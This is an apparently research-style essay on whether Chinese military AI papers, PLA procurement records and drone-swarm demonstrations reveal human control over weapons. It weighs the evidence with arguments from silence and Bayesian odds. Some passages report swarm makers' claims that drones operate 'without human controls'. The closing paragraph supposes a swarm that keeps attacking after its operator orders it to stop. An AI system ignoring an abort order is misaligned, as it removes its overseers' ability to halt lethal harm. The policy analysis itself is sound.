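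The dialogue has also exposed a difference in vocabulary. The two teams wrote parallel lists of definitions, which appeared in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and have grown since, most recently in January 2026. They had not agreed on a shared glossary by October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). The Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term absent from the American experts' vocabulary.

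This qualifies Kania's 2020 observation that the phrase was less established in Chinese writing than in American. Some Chinese specialists now define it more readily than their American counterparts, at least when talking to foreigners. But these specialists belong to a civilian-led group in an unofficial dialogue, and a PLA engineer who has never read their glossary could still leave the operator out of a model.

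## Do the publications match what the Chinese military buys and fields?

Chinese engineers publish on much the same subjects that the PLA tries to buy and that state television shows off. Target recognition, sensor data fusion and drone swarms appear in all three. The journals therefore probably deal with problems the military cares about. The overlap doesn't establish that papers come before purchases, and the purchases known so far reveal very little about who approves a strike.

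### What the PLA buys

Procurement documents are a useful check on the journals because officials write them to obtain a product, not to finish a degree or win a grant. CSET has published two studies of such documents from 2023 and 2024.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 PLA notices announcing the winners of AI-related contracts. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, used more models to extract prices and bidders, and checked a subset by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) won 90, more than any other state-owned company.

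Most of the contracts were small. The 2,090 notices that include a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which would pay for software, a study or a simulator but not a fleet of drones. The number of notices rose by 20 per cent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. (The study reports 16 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts.) The PLA may have published a larger share of its contracts in 2024, which would explain some of the increase.

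Contract titles can be nearly useless. Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm", a title that doesn't indicate what the algorithm is for.

Requests for proposals, which the PLA publishes before choosing a supplier, contain more detail. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 of them. A language model translated the requests, and the team read a large subset and checked the Chinese originals. The PLA wanted software to find, identify and track targets, especially submarines, ships and satellites, and to combine data from many kinds of sensors. It also wanted tools that a reader of the technical journals would not expect, such as a library for making deepfakes and a system to recover deleted data from phones. Many deadlines were only three to six months away,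 which suggests that the buyers were experimenting.

Neither study covers classified documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. They largely left out robotics and autonomous vehicles, which they plan to cover later, and did not count requests by task. They do not cite individual documents because the requests are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers must contact them to check a quotation.

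The two totals do not give a success rate. The 9,000 documents include early statements of intent, requests for quotations and open tenders, so one purchase may appear several times. The PLA also may not publish every award.

### Do the contracts mention human control?

If the PLA wants suppliers to build in a confirmation step or an abort function, it has to tell them, most obviously in a contract. None of the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe specifies an operator's approval, an abort function or explainable output. The closest is a cyber defence request for displays of network traffic that would help human operators spot anomalies and make better decisions. Another cyber defence buyer wanted software to act against vulnerabilities automatically.

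Some requests and contracts do involve testing. One buyer wanted three benchmark datasets for software that detects deepfakes, and another wanted to measure how well various encryption methods perform. A subsidiary of a missile and space conglomerate won a contract to develop performance measures for a sensor on the Rainbow-4 drone. All these tests measure whether the product works, so a sensor could pass even if nobody could stop the drone that carries it.

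PLA buyers can set very exact requirements. Some demanded cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million and up to 97 per cent accuracy in recognising a face turned 60 degrees to the side. A buyer who cared as much about an abort function could have set a time limit for it in seconds.

The study mostly set aside requests for armed drones, which weakens that argument. Software that only displays possible targets has no attack for an operator to abort. The PLA could also put such requirements in a secret annex, or in a general standard that applies to every supplier. And Probasco and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate capabilities, so they may have left out a routine clause about confirmation. The absence of human control from their report is therefore weak evidence that the requests omitted it, and even weaker evidence that the weapons lack it.

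CSET could settle part of this with little effort, since it already holds the texts and translations. It could search for terms such as 人工确认 ("manual confirmation"), 中止 ("abort") and 可解释 ("explainable") in the requests for systems that select targets or steer armed drones. Even five clear examples would establish that some PLA buyers require a human step. Finding none would mean less, because the requirement could appear in the annexes or standards instead.

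A few award titles do suggest human involvement. A CETC institute won a contract for a "Medium-Range General-Purpose UAV Control Simulation System", and the maker of the Rainbow drones won one for a ground-control simulator. These are probably training devices, which would mean the PLA expects people to operate the drones. Northwestern Polytechnical University also received about $167,000 to develop a "Multimodal Human-Machine Integrated Intelligent Decision Control System", but it is unclear from the title whether the human or the machine makes the decisions.

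In February 2026 the PLA banned a small IT firm from military procurement for a year for falsifying bid documents, according to *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026). Such oversight of suppliers protects the PLA from dishonest sellers but has no bearing on an operator's control over a weapon.

### Parades and demonstrations

The military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 featured unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Official media praised the "high degree of intelligentisation" of the forces taking part. Wang and colleagues note that the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, gave three examples: unmanned combat systems, simulations to rehearse the parade, and AI to register and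 monitor equipment. Only the first is a weapon, and spectators at a parade can see a drone's airframe but not what its software can do.

Wang and colleagues cite footage of the GJ-11, a combat drone, flying with a crewed J-20 fighter as an example of what research on formation control could be used for. The footage supports the view that the PLA is working on teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but flying together is the easier part of such teaming. It does not show whether the J-20's crew, a ground station or the drone's own software would release the GJ-11's weapons.

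On 25 March 2026 state television broadcast the first full demonstration of Atlas, a CETC swarm system that launches drones from a truck. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports that the system identified the command vehicle by itself among three similar-looking targets, and that a drone then locked on and hit it. A blind guess would have picked the right target one time in three. Repeated successes would be much more convincing, but the broadcast describes only one, and viewers cannot know how many rehearsals failed.

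CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) quotes an engineer at the demonstration: "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." So a person knew the strike was coming and presumably could have held it back. Somebody had probably told the system to look for a command vehicle. In this demonstration, "autonomous" seems to describe how the software recognised and attacked the target after people had decided what to attack and when.

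Routine training is better evidence of what the PLA has in service. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch 14*, describe footage from 4 January 2026 in which a naval unit practised shooting down several attack drones flown by a mock enemy. They note that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's annual training requirements. But the drones may not have been a swarm, since each could have had its own pilot.

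### What is left for one operator with 200 drones?

On 20 January 2026, state television reported a test of 200 drones by the National University of Defense Technology. The drones switched between reconnaissance, diversion and strike during the test, according to Morris and colleagues.

One person cannot fly 200 aircraft, but an operator does not need to watch every drone to approve every strike. The workload depends on which decisions the designers reserve for the person and how often those decisions arise:

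| What the operator decides | Assumed pace | Time for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every change of role | Each drone changes role every 20 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Every strike, in a long patrol | 20 strikes in an hour | 3 minutes |
| Every strike, in a massed attack | One strike every 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| The mission as a whole | Once, before launch | As long as the commander allows |

The three-second pace is the rate at which Atlas launches drones, which may not be the rate at which they arrive. One person could examine each target properly during a long patrol, even with 200 drones in the air, but in a massed attack could only approve targets in groups or in advance. Chinese military writers are particularly interested in massed attacks that overwhelm defences, so the third row is probably closer to what they have in mind than the second.

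The designers also expect the drones to lose contact with their operators. 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm* reports that an anti-jamming algorithm lets the university's drones continue without that contact. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) quotes a stronger claim from CETC's engineers, who say their 96 drones can complete the mission together "even with zero signal" and "operate entirely on their own without human controls".

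If the mission is an attack, this conflicts with China's diplomatic position that a weapon is acceptable only if people can suspend it at any time. The engineers may have meant only that the drones can hold formation and finish a search. "Controls" could also refer only to steering. The engineers were also promoting a product, and a swarm that stops its mission when jammed would be hard to sell. Hosford thinks similar claims by China's civilian drone industry make CETC's more credible. They make the technology more plausible, but they also come from sellers and are no substitute for a test.

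### Research on weapons, reports about warehouses

Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster decision loops and of coordination among many machines. Yet earlier in the same paper, they write that swarm concepts are "already being tested on physical platforms", and cite the January broadcast. These statements conflict partly because their main review ended in July 2025, six months before the broadcast. A university test also differs from use by a combat unit. Norinco's strike-planning software, which sent out drones in a PLA exercise, is a more serious exception to their finding.

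The claim still holds in a narrower form. Chinese institutions have tested and demonstrated cooperating drones, but no public source establishes that a combat unit has a swarm like the university's or Atlas in regular service. The accounts of the demonstrations also give no measurements, such as how many targets the software misidentified or how much time it saved.

Most of the research is about weapons, but most reports of actual use come from logistics. Army, navy and air force units in several provinces have described using AI to run their warehouses. AI may be easier to introduce there because mistakes are less serious. But Wang and colleagues observe that Chinese media rarely cover AI in weapons in as much depth as AI in logistics, so the difference may partly reflect what the PLA is willing to publicise.

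Changes in organisation are harder to dismiss as publicity, since they cost much more than publishing an essay. In April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to run its networks, and in June 2025 it announced a university for the new force, with courses in big data and data links. These changes fit the journals' interest in moving data between sensors and weapons.

At a Politburo meeting on 30 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and the gradual creation of an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). The word "gradual" suggests that he does not think the PLA has such a system yet. He also called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation" and better supervision of major projects. Xinhua reports the call for supervision together with the fight against corruption, so it probably concerns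 money and quality more than an operator's authority. Xinhua's short summary does not mention human control of weapons, though Xi may have.

### Do papers predict purchases?

The available evidence covers the wrong dates to show whether the publications predict what the military buys. The papers RAND examined are mostly from January 2024 to July 2025, while the contracts and requests CSET examined are from 2023 and 2024. Many of the papers therefore appeared after the purchases they might seem to predict. A university can also win a contract and later publish a paper from the work. Research institutions won 423 of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues analysed, including one at Harbin Engineering University for software that reassigns tasks within a swarm of underwater drones.

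For drone swarms, the writing came before the hardware if the record starts in 2020, but after it if the record starts in 2017. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that CETC flew 119 small drones together in June 2017 and 200 that November. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, finds that the PLA was discussing by 2020 how one command node could coordinate dozens of drones. In 2023 or 2024 the PLA requested a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once, at distances of over 200 miles. CETC introduced its current launch truck, the Swarm-2, in 2024, according to Report's *China unveils 96-unit Atlas drone swarm system* (2026).

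Whether a paper came before or after the hardware can depend on which date is used. *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) was submitted in August 2024 and published the following spring. It was published after CETC unveiled the Swarm-2 truck but may have been written before.

Chen and Hsu, two Taiwanese officers who studied Chinese swarms in about 2020, found that PLA researchers' views and the state of development were closely linked and reinforced each other. That description is reasonable, but it does not establish which came first. Chen and Hsu also stress how heavily American programmes influenced the Chinese work. If engineers and buyers both respond to the same American drone, papers and purchases will rise together even if neither affects the other.

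The university's 200-drone test has a similar problem. The researcher whom state television quoted works in the same college as a contributor to *2025年无人机热点回眸* (Duan, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a review of the year's advances in drones. The college's papers and its demonstration therefore cannot independently confirm each other.

### How to test it

Researchers would first need to settle on a list of narrow topics before looking at any purchases. "Reassigning tasks when an underwater drone drops out" is about the right scope, while "swarms" is too broad because some purchase will always match it. For each topic, they would record when authors submitted papers, when the PLA published requests and awards, and when a working system first appeared with a military unit.

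They would also have to include topics that led nowhere. Suppose that they follow 40 topics and get these results:

| | PLA later issued a request | PLA did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp rise in papers | 8 | 12 |
| No sharp rise | 4 | 16 |

A request followed only 8 of the 20 surges in papers. A surge would double the chance of a purchase, from 20 to 40 per cent, but predicting a purchase from one would still be wrong more often than right. An analyst who started from the 12 purchases might overrate the journals as a guide, because papers had surged before two-thirds of them. With only 40 topics, a gap at least this large between the two rates would arise by chance about three times in ten. The researchers would need roughly 80 topics in each row to detect such a difference reliably.

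With yearly counts, they could estimate a simple model:

Tᵢ,ₜ = a + b × Pᵢ,ₜ₋₂ + c × Tᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + d × Uᵢ,ₜ₋₂

Here T is the number of requests on topic *i* in year *t*, P is the number of papers submitted two years earlier, and U is the number of American programmes on the topic at that time. The previous year's requests are included because the PLA tends to keep buying what it already buys. If *b* is clearly above zero, papers help predict purchases even after accounting for the other two factors. The researchers should also try other delays and check the model on years they did not use to build it. Xi's speech would complicate any series that runs past July 2026, since engineers and buyers will both want to be seen responding to it.

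The data would take some effort to assemble. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study from CSET, covers nearly 350 AI contracts from 2020, but it includes purchases by state-owned defence companies, while the later studies cover only the PLA. The dataset from McFaul and colleagues also lacks a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023. Because the PLA's requests disappear from the internet, researchers would have to rely on archives like CSET's or start saving new requests now.

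Comparing a PLA request with papers on the same system could reveal more about human control than any of these counts. For the underwater swarm, researchers could look for the Harbin team's papers on the same software and check them against the original request. If the PLA had asked for a step in which an operator confirms the new tasks, and the papers left it out, that would be direct evidence that a Chinese engineer can omit the operator from a paper about a system that has one.

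## Which explanations of the scarcity fit the evidence?

Wang and colleagues could not determine why PLA researchers write so little about escalation, uncontrolled AI and similar risks, but name three possible reasons. The researchers may lack interest in these risks or fail to appreciate them. The PLA may confine such sensitive subjects to classified or internal journals. Or it may think they are better covered by researchers outside the military, who focus more on safety. The RAND team found no PLA work on "politically reliable" AI, and suggests this may be because the PLA assumes that any AI it uses already meets the Party's requirements.

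All four explanations also apply to the narrower question of why technical papers seldom mention a person who approves or stops an attack. There are at least two other possible explanations. Engineers in every country may leave the subject out, and Chinese authors may think it unsafe to criticise.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers everywhere omit the subject | Western papers on the same problems mention operators about as rarely | A matched count in which Western papers mention them far more often |
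| PLA authors discuss it only in classified or internal journals | Open papers that cite restricted manuals or standards on approval and aborts | Internal journals with just as little on the subject |
| The PLA leaves it to civilian and legal scholars | A large civilian literature on operators' authority, which military engineers use | Civilian journals with just as little, or engineers who never see the work |
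| Everyone assumes that officers command | Specifications with an approval step that the papers omit | Specifications with no such step |
| Criticism is politically risky | Gaps where a remark would embarrass a superior, and frank discussion elsewhere | Authors who safely criticise named Chinese weapons for lacking an abort function |
| The PLA attaches little weight to control | Weapons, tests and courses that neglect it too | An enforced rule that operators must be able to stop an attack |

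Several of these could be true at once, since a graduate student and a missile designer may leave out the officer for different reasons.

### Habit, secrecy and division of labour

Some evidence from the United States suggests that engineers generally omit the subject. CSET searched the American military's 2020 science and technology programmes for the word "trust", because trust matters when people have to work with machines. According to Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* (2020), the word appeared in only 18 of the 789 research components on autonomy (about 2 per cent) and 11 of the 287 on AI (about 4 per cent).

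These are programme descriptions rather than journal papers, and trusting a machine is different from being able to stop it. But the Pentagon had published its directive on autonomous weapons eight years earlier, and an analyst who relied on the programme descriptions could easily have concluded that the United States had no such policy. An analyst who reads only Chinese engineering papers could make the same mistake about China.

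Some European projects study how people control swarms, so the habit is not universal. Nobody can say how common it is without a matched count.

The secrecy explanation is plausible for launch procedures, which any army would want to hide. However, Wang and colleagues offer it only as a possibility and cite no internal article on the subject. It is also very hard to test. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, recall Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small to detect from Earth. We would have no evidence of the teapot whether or not it existed, so the lack of evidence cannot help us decide. Similarly, if the PLA would publish work on operator approval only in restricted journals, finding none in the open ones cannot help outsiders decide whether such work exists.

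Secrecy also doesn't explain why many of the writers Bresnick reviewed for CSET openly feared uncontrollable escalation. The PLA evidently allows writers to discuss loss of control, though it may well forbid them from publishing details of who can fire which weapons.

The RAND team's suggestion about outside researchers has more support. They cite the AI safety framework that China's internet regulator released in September 2025 as an example of discussion by non-military experts. Chinese specialists also take part in the Brookings dialogue on human control. Su and Yuan's collection on nuclear command has mostly civilian contributors, but this cannot show that soldiers leave the subject to civilians. The European Leadership Network (2023), which commissioned it alongside collections on French, Russian and British thinking, asked for the views of non-governmental experts.

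PLA authors have also written about accountability, which would be unnecessary under a strict division of labour. Civilians could do only part of the work. A law professor can explain why somebody must be able to call off a strike, but would need access to a particular munition to find out whether it aborts on command.

### Assumed authority and political risk

Engineers may leave out the commander because they take the commander's role for granted. *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025) finds that the demand for loyalty to the Party permeates the PLA's organisational culture. Engineers in this culture might see no need to add that software is under a commander's control. A PLA Daily writer quoted in the RAND survey compares new equipment to a violin, whose quality matters less than the player's skill.

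Stephen Chen of the *South China Morning Post* reports that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces. Researchers at a college of the PLA National Defense University built an "AI commander" with supreme authority over virtual forces in war games, but they confined it to the laboratory. The reported ban fits the idea that human command is settled, but it concerns the top of the hierarchy and would not stop a loitering munition from choosing its own target.

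PLA Daily repeats the affirmations often, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because people don't usually keep repeating what nobody doubts. Military newspapers do repeat accepted principles, though, so the objection is not decisive. A stronger objection is that Kong and colleagues, in the same newspaper, treat responsibility for a killing by an autonomous agent as an open question. Wang and colleagues are also cautious about their own version of the idea, and say someone still needs to examine whether the PLA's default assumption about political reliability is valid or practicable.

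If authors take authority for granted, the authority they assume seems to be the military's more than the Party's. Lim found that PLA Daily articles defending human command used operational language well over 20 times as often as the language of Party control. Lim warns against reading too much into this ratio because an officer who defends the commander's role may also be protecting the officer corps from political interference.

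Political risk keeps some subjects out of print. Yang (2026), in *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, expects Xi to put loyalty ahead of competence when he refills the Central Military Commission. An ambitious officer would conclude that it is safer to avoid sensitive subjects. Lim's findings on PLA Daily fit this explanation. About 340 of its articles link AI to training data, data quality or similar subjects, and the phrase for faked data (数据造假) appeared 24 times in the first half of 2026, compared with six in all of 2025. But Lim found no article pointing out that purges give frightened officers a reason to send false reports to their superiors, and that those reports may end up in the data for military AI.

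The leadership knows about the false reports, because disciplinary regulations from the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". Lim therefore thinks the gap exists either because PLA writers recognise the connection but cannot publish it, or because nobody has made it. Lim thinks open sources cannot show which is right.

Human approval of strikes is a much safer subject than Xi's purges. A writer who says that commanders must decide agrees with a line the newspaper prints constantly. Liu reported that its editors have even published a warning that AI may flatter commanders into mistakes. Fear of criticism therefore doesn't explain well why an engineer leaves an officer out of a general algorithm. It would explain much better why nobody reports that a weapon already in service cannot be stopped, since anyone who did would be accusing the officials who bought it.

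### Does the PLA simply not care?

Indifference alone would explain the missing officer. It would also fit the lack of abort functions in the purchase requests that CSET describes, and perhaps Major General Zhu's call to automate real-time decisions.

But some of the worries that PLA authors express would make little sense if they did not care about human control. Wang and colleagues found scholars who fear that AI will make mistakes so unlike human ones that users overlook them, which is a worry about whether a person can check the machine. The calls to train officers in AI also suggest a concern for human control.

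The PLA may also have no single view of operator approval. An engineer can be indifferent to it while a military lawyer considers it essential and a commander has never thought about it. The technical papers are better evidence of what engineers think than of what lawyers or commanders think.

Engineering habit and assumed authority seem to best explain why the papers leave out the officer, and secrecy probably explains why they leave out launch rules. The evidence for indifference to oversight is weaker, mainly because the same gap would appear in the journals of an army that cared a good deal about it.

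### When an argument from silence works

*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) examines arguments from silence and sets out three conditions for them, which John Lange collected in 1966 from handbooks for historians. A surviving document must not mention the event, its author must have intended to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author could not have overlooked. The paper uses the example of "Silver Blaze", in which Sherlock Holmes infers that a stable's dog knew the thief because it did not bark on the night a racehorse was stolen.

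A typical paper on target assignment fails the second condition because its author lists the constraints on an algorithm, not every step in the chain of command. It may also fail the third, since a university researcher might never have seen a launch procedure. If the analyst has read only the abstract, the first is in doubt too. A missile brigade's manual that listed every step from detection to launch would meet all three, so if it didn't mention an approving officer, that would be strong evidence that no officer's approval was required.

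Duncan notes that Holmes's inference was weaker than it looks, because the dog might have been asleep, drugged or eating. But Holmes used the dog's silence as a lead and went on to find stronger evidence. Analysts could likewise use the Chinese papers to decide which weapons' specifications and training manuals are most worth finding.

Archaeologists rely on silence more confidently than most historians. When excavations at Et-Tell, usually identified as the biblical city of Ai, found nothing significant from the relevant centuries, many scholars concluded that the conquest described in the Book of Joshua had not happened there. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, defends such reasoning because inhabited sites leave a great many durable objects and excavators search them thoroughly. In a simple case, the strength of the inference is:

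(1 − αq) / (1 − α)

Here α is the chance that the search detects a trace if there is one, and q is the chance that a stray object lies on a site where nobody lived. The result is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable it is to find nothing at an uninhabited site than at an inhabited one. Wallach sets q at 0.1. A careful excavation with α at 0.8 then has a ratio of 4.6, which is respectable evidence. If someone just walks over the field once and looks at the ground, α may be 0.2, and the ratio falls to about 1.2.

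A review of abstracts can miss topics that the full papers discuss, so gaps in the RAND survey may mean little. Wang and colleagues found less in the journals they reviewed about AI for search and rescue than about other kinds of logistics. They warned that this did not necessarily indicate a lack of interest, because the work might be in other journals, and PLA news coverage did report AI and drones on search and patrol operations. The scarcity of material on human control should be read with the same caution.

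Wallach also warns against generalising from the places searched to everywhere else. For many years archaeologists found no sign of people in the Americas before about 13,500 years ago and concluded that nobody had arrived earlier. Discoveries at other sites later strongly challenged that conclusion. The sixteen journals likewise contain a small part of what the PLA and the defence industry write.

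A few mentions of an officer should not reverse the conclusion either. If a paper's introduction includes a sentence about commanders keeping final authority, the author may have copied it from a speech and then ignored it in the model.

### What the silence is worth in numbers

Young and colleagues write Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, in terms of odds:

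odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 per cent probability that the PLA is indifferent to human control. The analyst thinks silence in the technical journals is 95 per cent likely if the PLA is indifferent, and 80 per cent likely if it is not, because habit, secrecy and the other explanations would produce it anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19, so the silence raises the probability of indifference from 50 to only 54 per cent.

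The analyst then considers the frequent statements in PLA Daily that commanders decide. If such statements are 95 per cent likely from a PLA that cares about control, the result depends on how likely they are from one that does not:

| Evidence | Probability if the PLA is indifferent | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Probability of indifference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence in the technical journals | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
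| Silence, plus affirmations an indifferent PLA would print half the time | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 38% |
| Silence, plus affirmations an indifferent PLA would print almost anyway | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 53% |

(In the last two rows, the middle columns refer to the affirmations alone.)

All these inputs are invented. Duncan objects that Bayes' rule cannot produce a numerical answer without numbers, and nobody has measured these. The example still shows which number matters most. If a matched count showed that engineers usually mention the operator when their armed forces take control seriously, the 80 per cent might fall to 20, and the same silence would then raise the probability of indifference to 83 per cent.

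With the original figures, the scarcity is only weak evidence that the PLA is indifferent. It raises an analyst's confidence from 20 per cent to 23, or from 80 per cent to 83.

The model used by Young and colleagues suggests how to choose between the last two rows. In it, what a source says depends on what it knows, what it wants the audience to believe, and how much accuracy matters. They tested the model on 325 British adults, who read about a politician ignoring a question on the government's tax reforms. Participants drew the strongest conclusions when the politician was the finance minister and the question came in Parliament, where lying was illegal. They inferred less from the silence of a junior member of the governing party, who might know nothing about the reforms.

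Engineers resemble the junior politician, because many of them probably don't know who authorises a launch, and nobody has asked them. PLA Daily is different because its editors want readers to believe that the army is under proper command, and outsiders can rarely catch them exaggerating. In the model, a source with a strong bias and little need for accuracy makes the claim whether or not it is true. That favours 90 per cent over 50, so the affirmations may change the estimate very little.

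Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the sources are independent once we know whether the PLA is indifferent, and they may not be. If the PLA expects its newspaper to state principles and its journals to publish methods, one decision produces both the affirmations in the newspaper and the silence in the journals. The analyst would then need to estimate how likely the two are to occur together, because treating them as separate evidence would make the answer look more precise than it is.

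### The case for treating the silence as a warning

The journals may still give cause for concern, even if the PLA sincerely wants people in control. An officer can stop an attack only if several things work. Suppose that the officer notices the problem nine times out of ten and, having noticed it, understands it in time on eight occasions out of ten. The radio carries the order nine times out of ten, and the weapon obeys 95 per cent of the time. The chance that the attack stops is:

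0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.62

A newspaper article about the commander's final authority doesn't change any of these figures. Engineers have to improve the display and the radio link, testers have to measure how often the abort fails, and instructors have to teach officers when to doubt the software. CSET points out that people tend to trust machines too little or too much, and that each tendency brings its own risks in war. A regulation that puts a human in charge will not remove either tendency.

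Critics in the United States also doubt that human checks can keep up with AI targeting, even though the country has a published directive and a much more open debate than China does. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington about this concern.

Lim makes a related argument about the purges and false reporting. An army that cannot name a problem in its own press cannot debate it there, circulate a correction or train against it. The same would apply to human control if hundreds of papers proposed better ways to assign targets and hardly any measured whether an officer could stop the resulting attack. Researchers would have no shared findings on how officers fail, so each weapons team would have to learn from its own accidents.

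The best reply is that armies also learn outside open journals. Weapons designers can test an abort function at a closed range, and academies can teach officers to use it without publishing a paper. PLA authors do openly propose AI courses, and Xi has called for rigorous testing.

I find this reply convincing against the claim that the PLA neither tests nor teaches human control, because the journals cannot establish that.

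The tests may not measure whether a system obeys its operator. Varma (2026) reports in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* that Xi described combat capability as the criterion for judging modernisation. A swarm that kept attacking after its operator ordered it to stop could score well on that criterion, unless the testers also scored obedience to the order.
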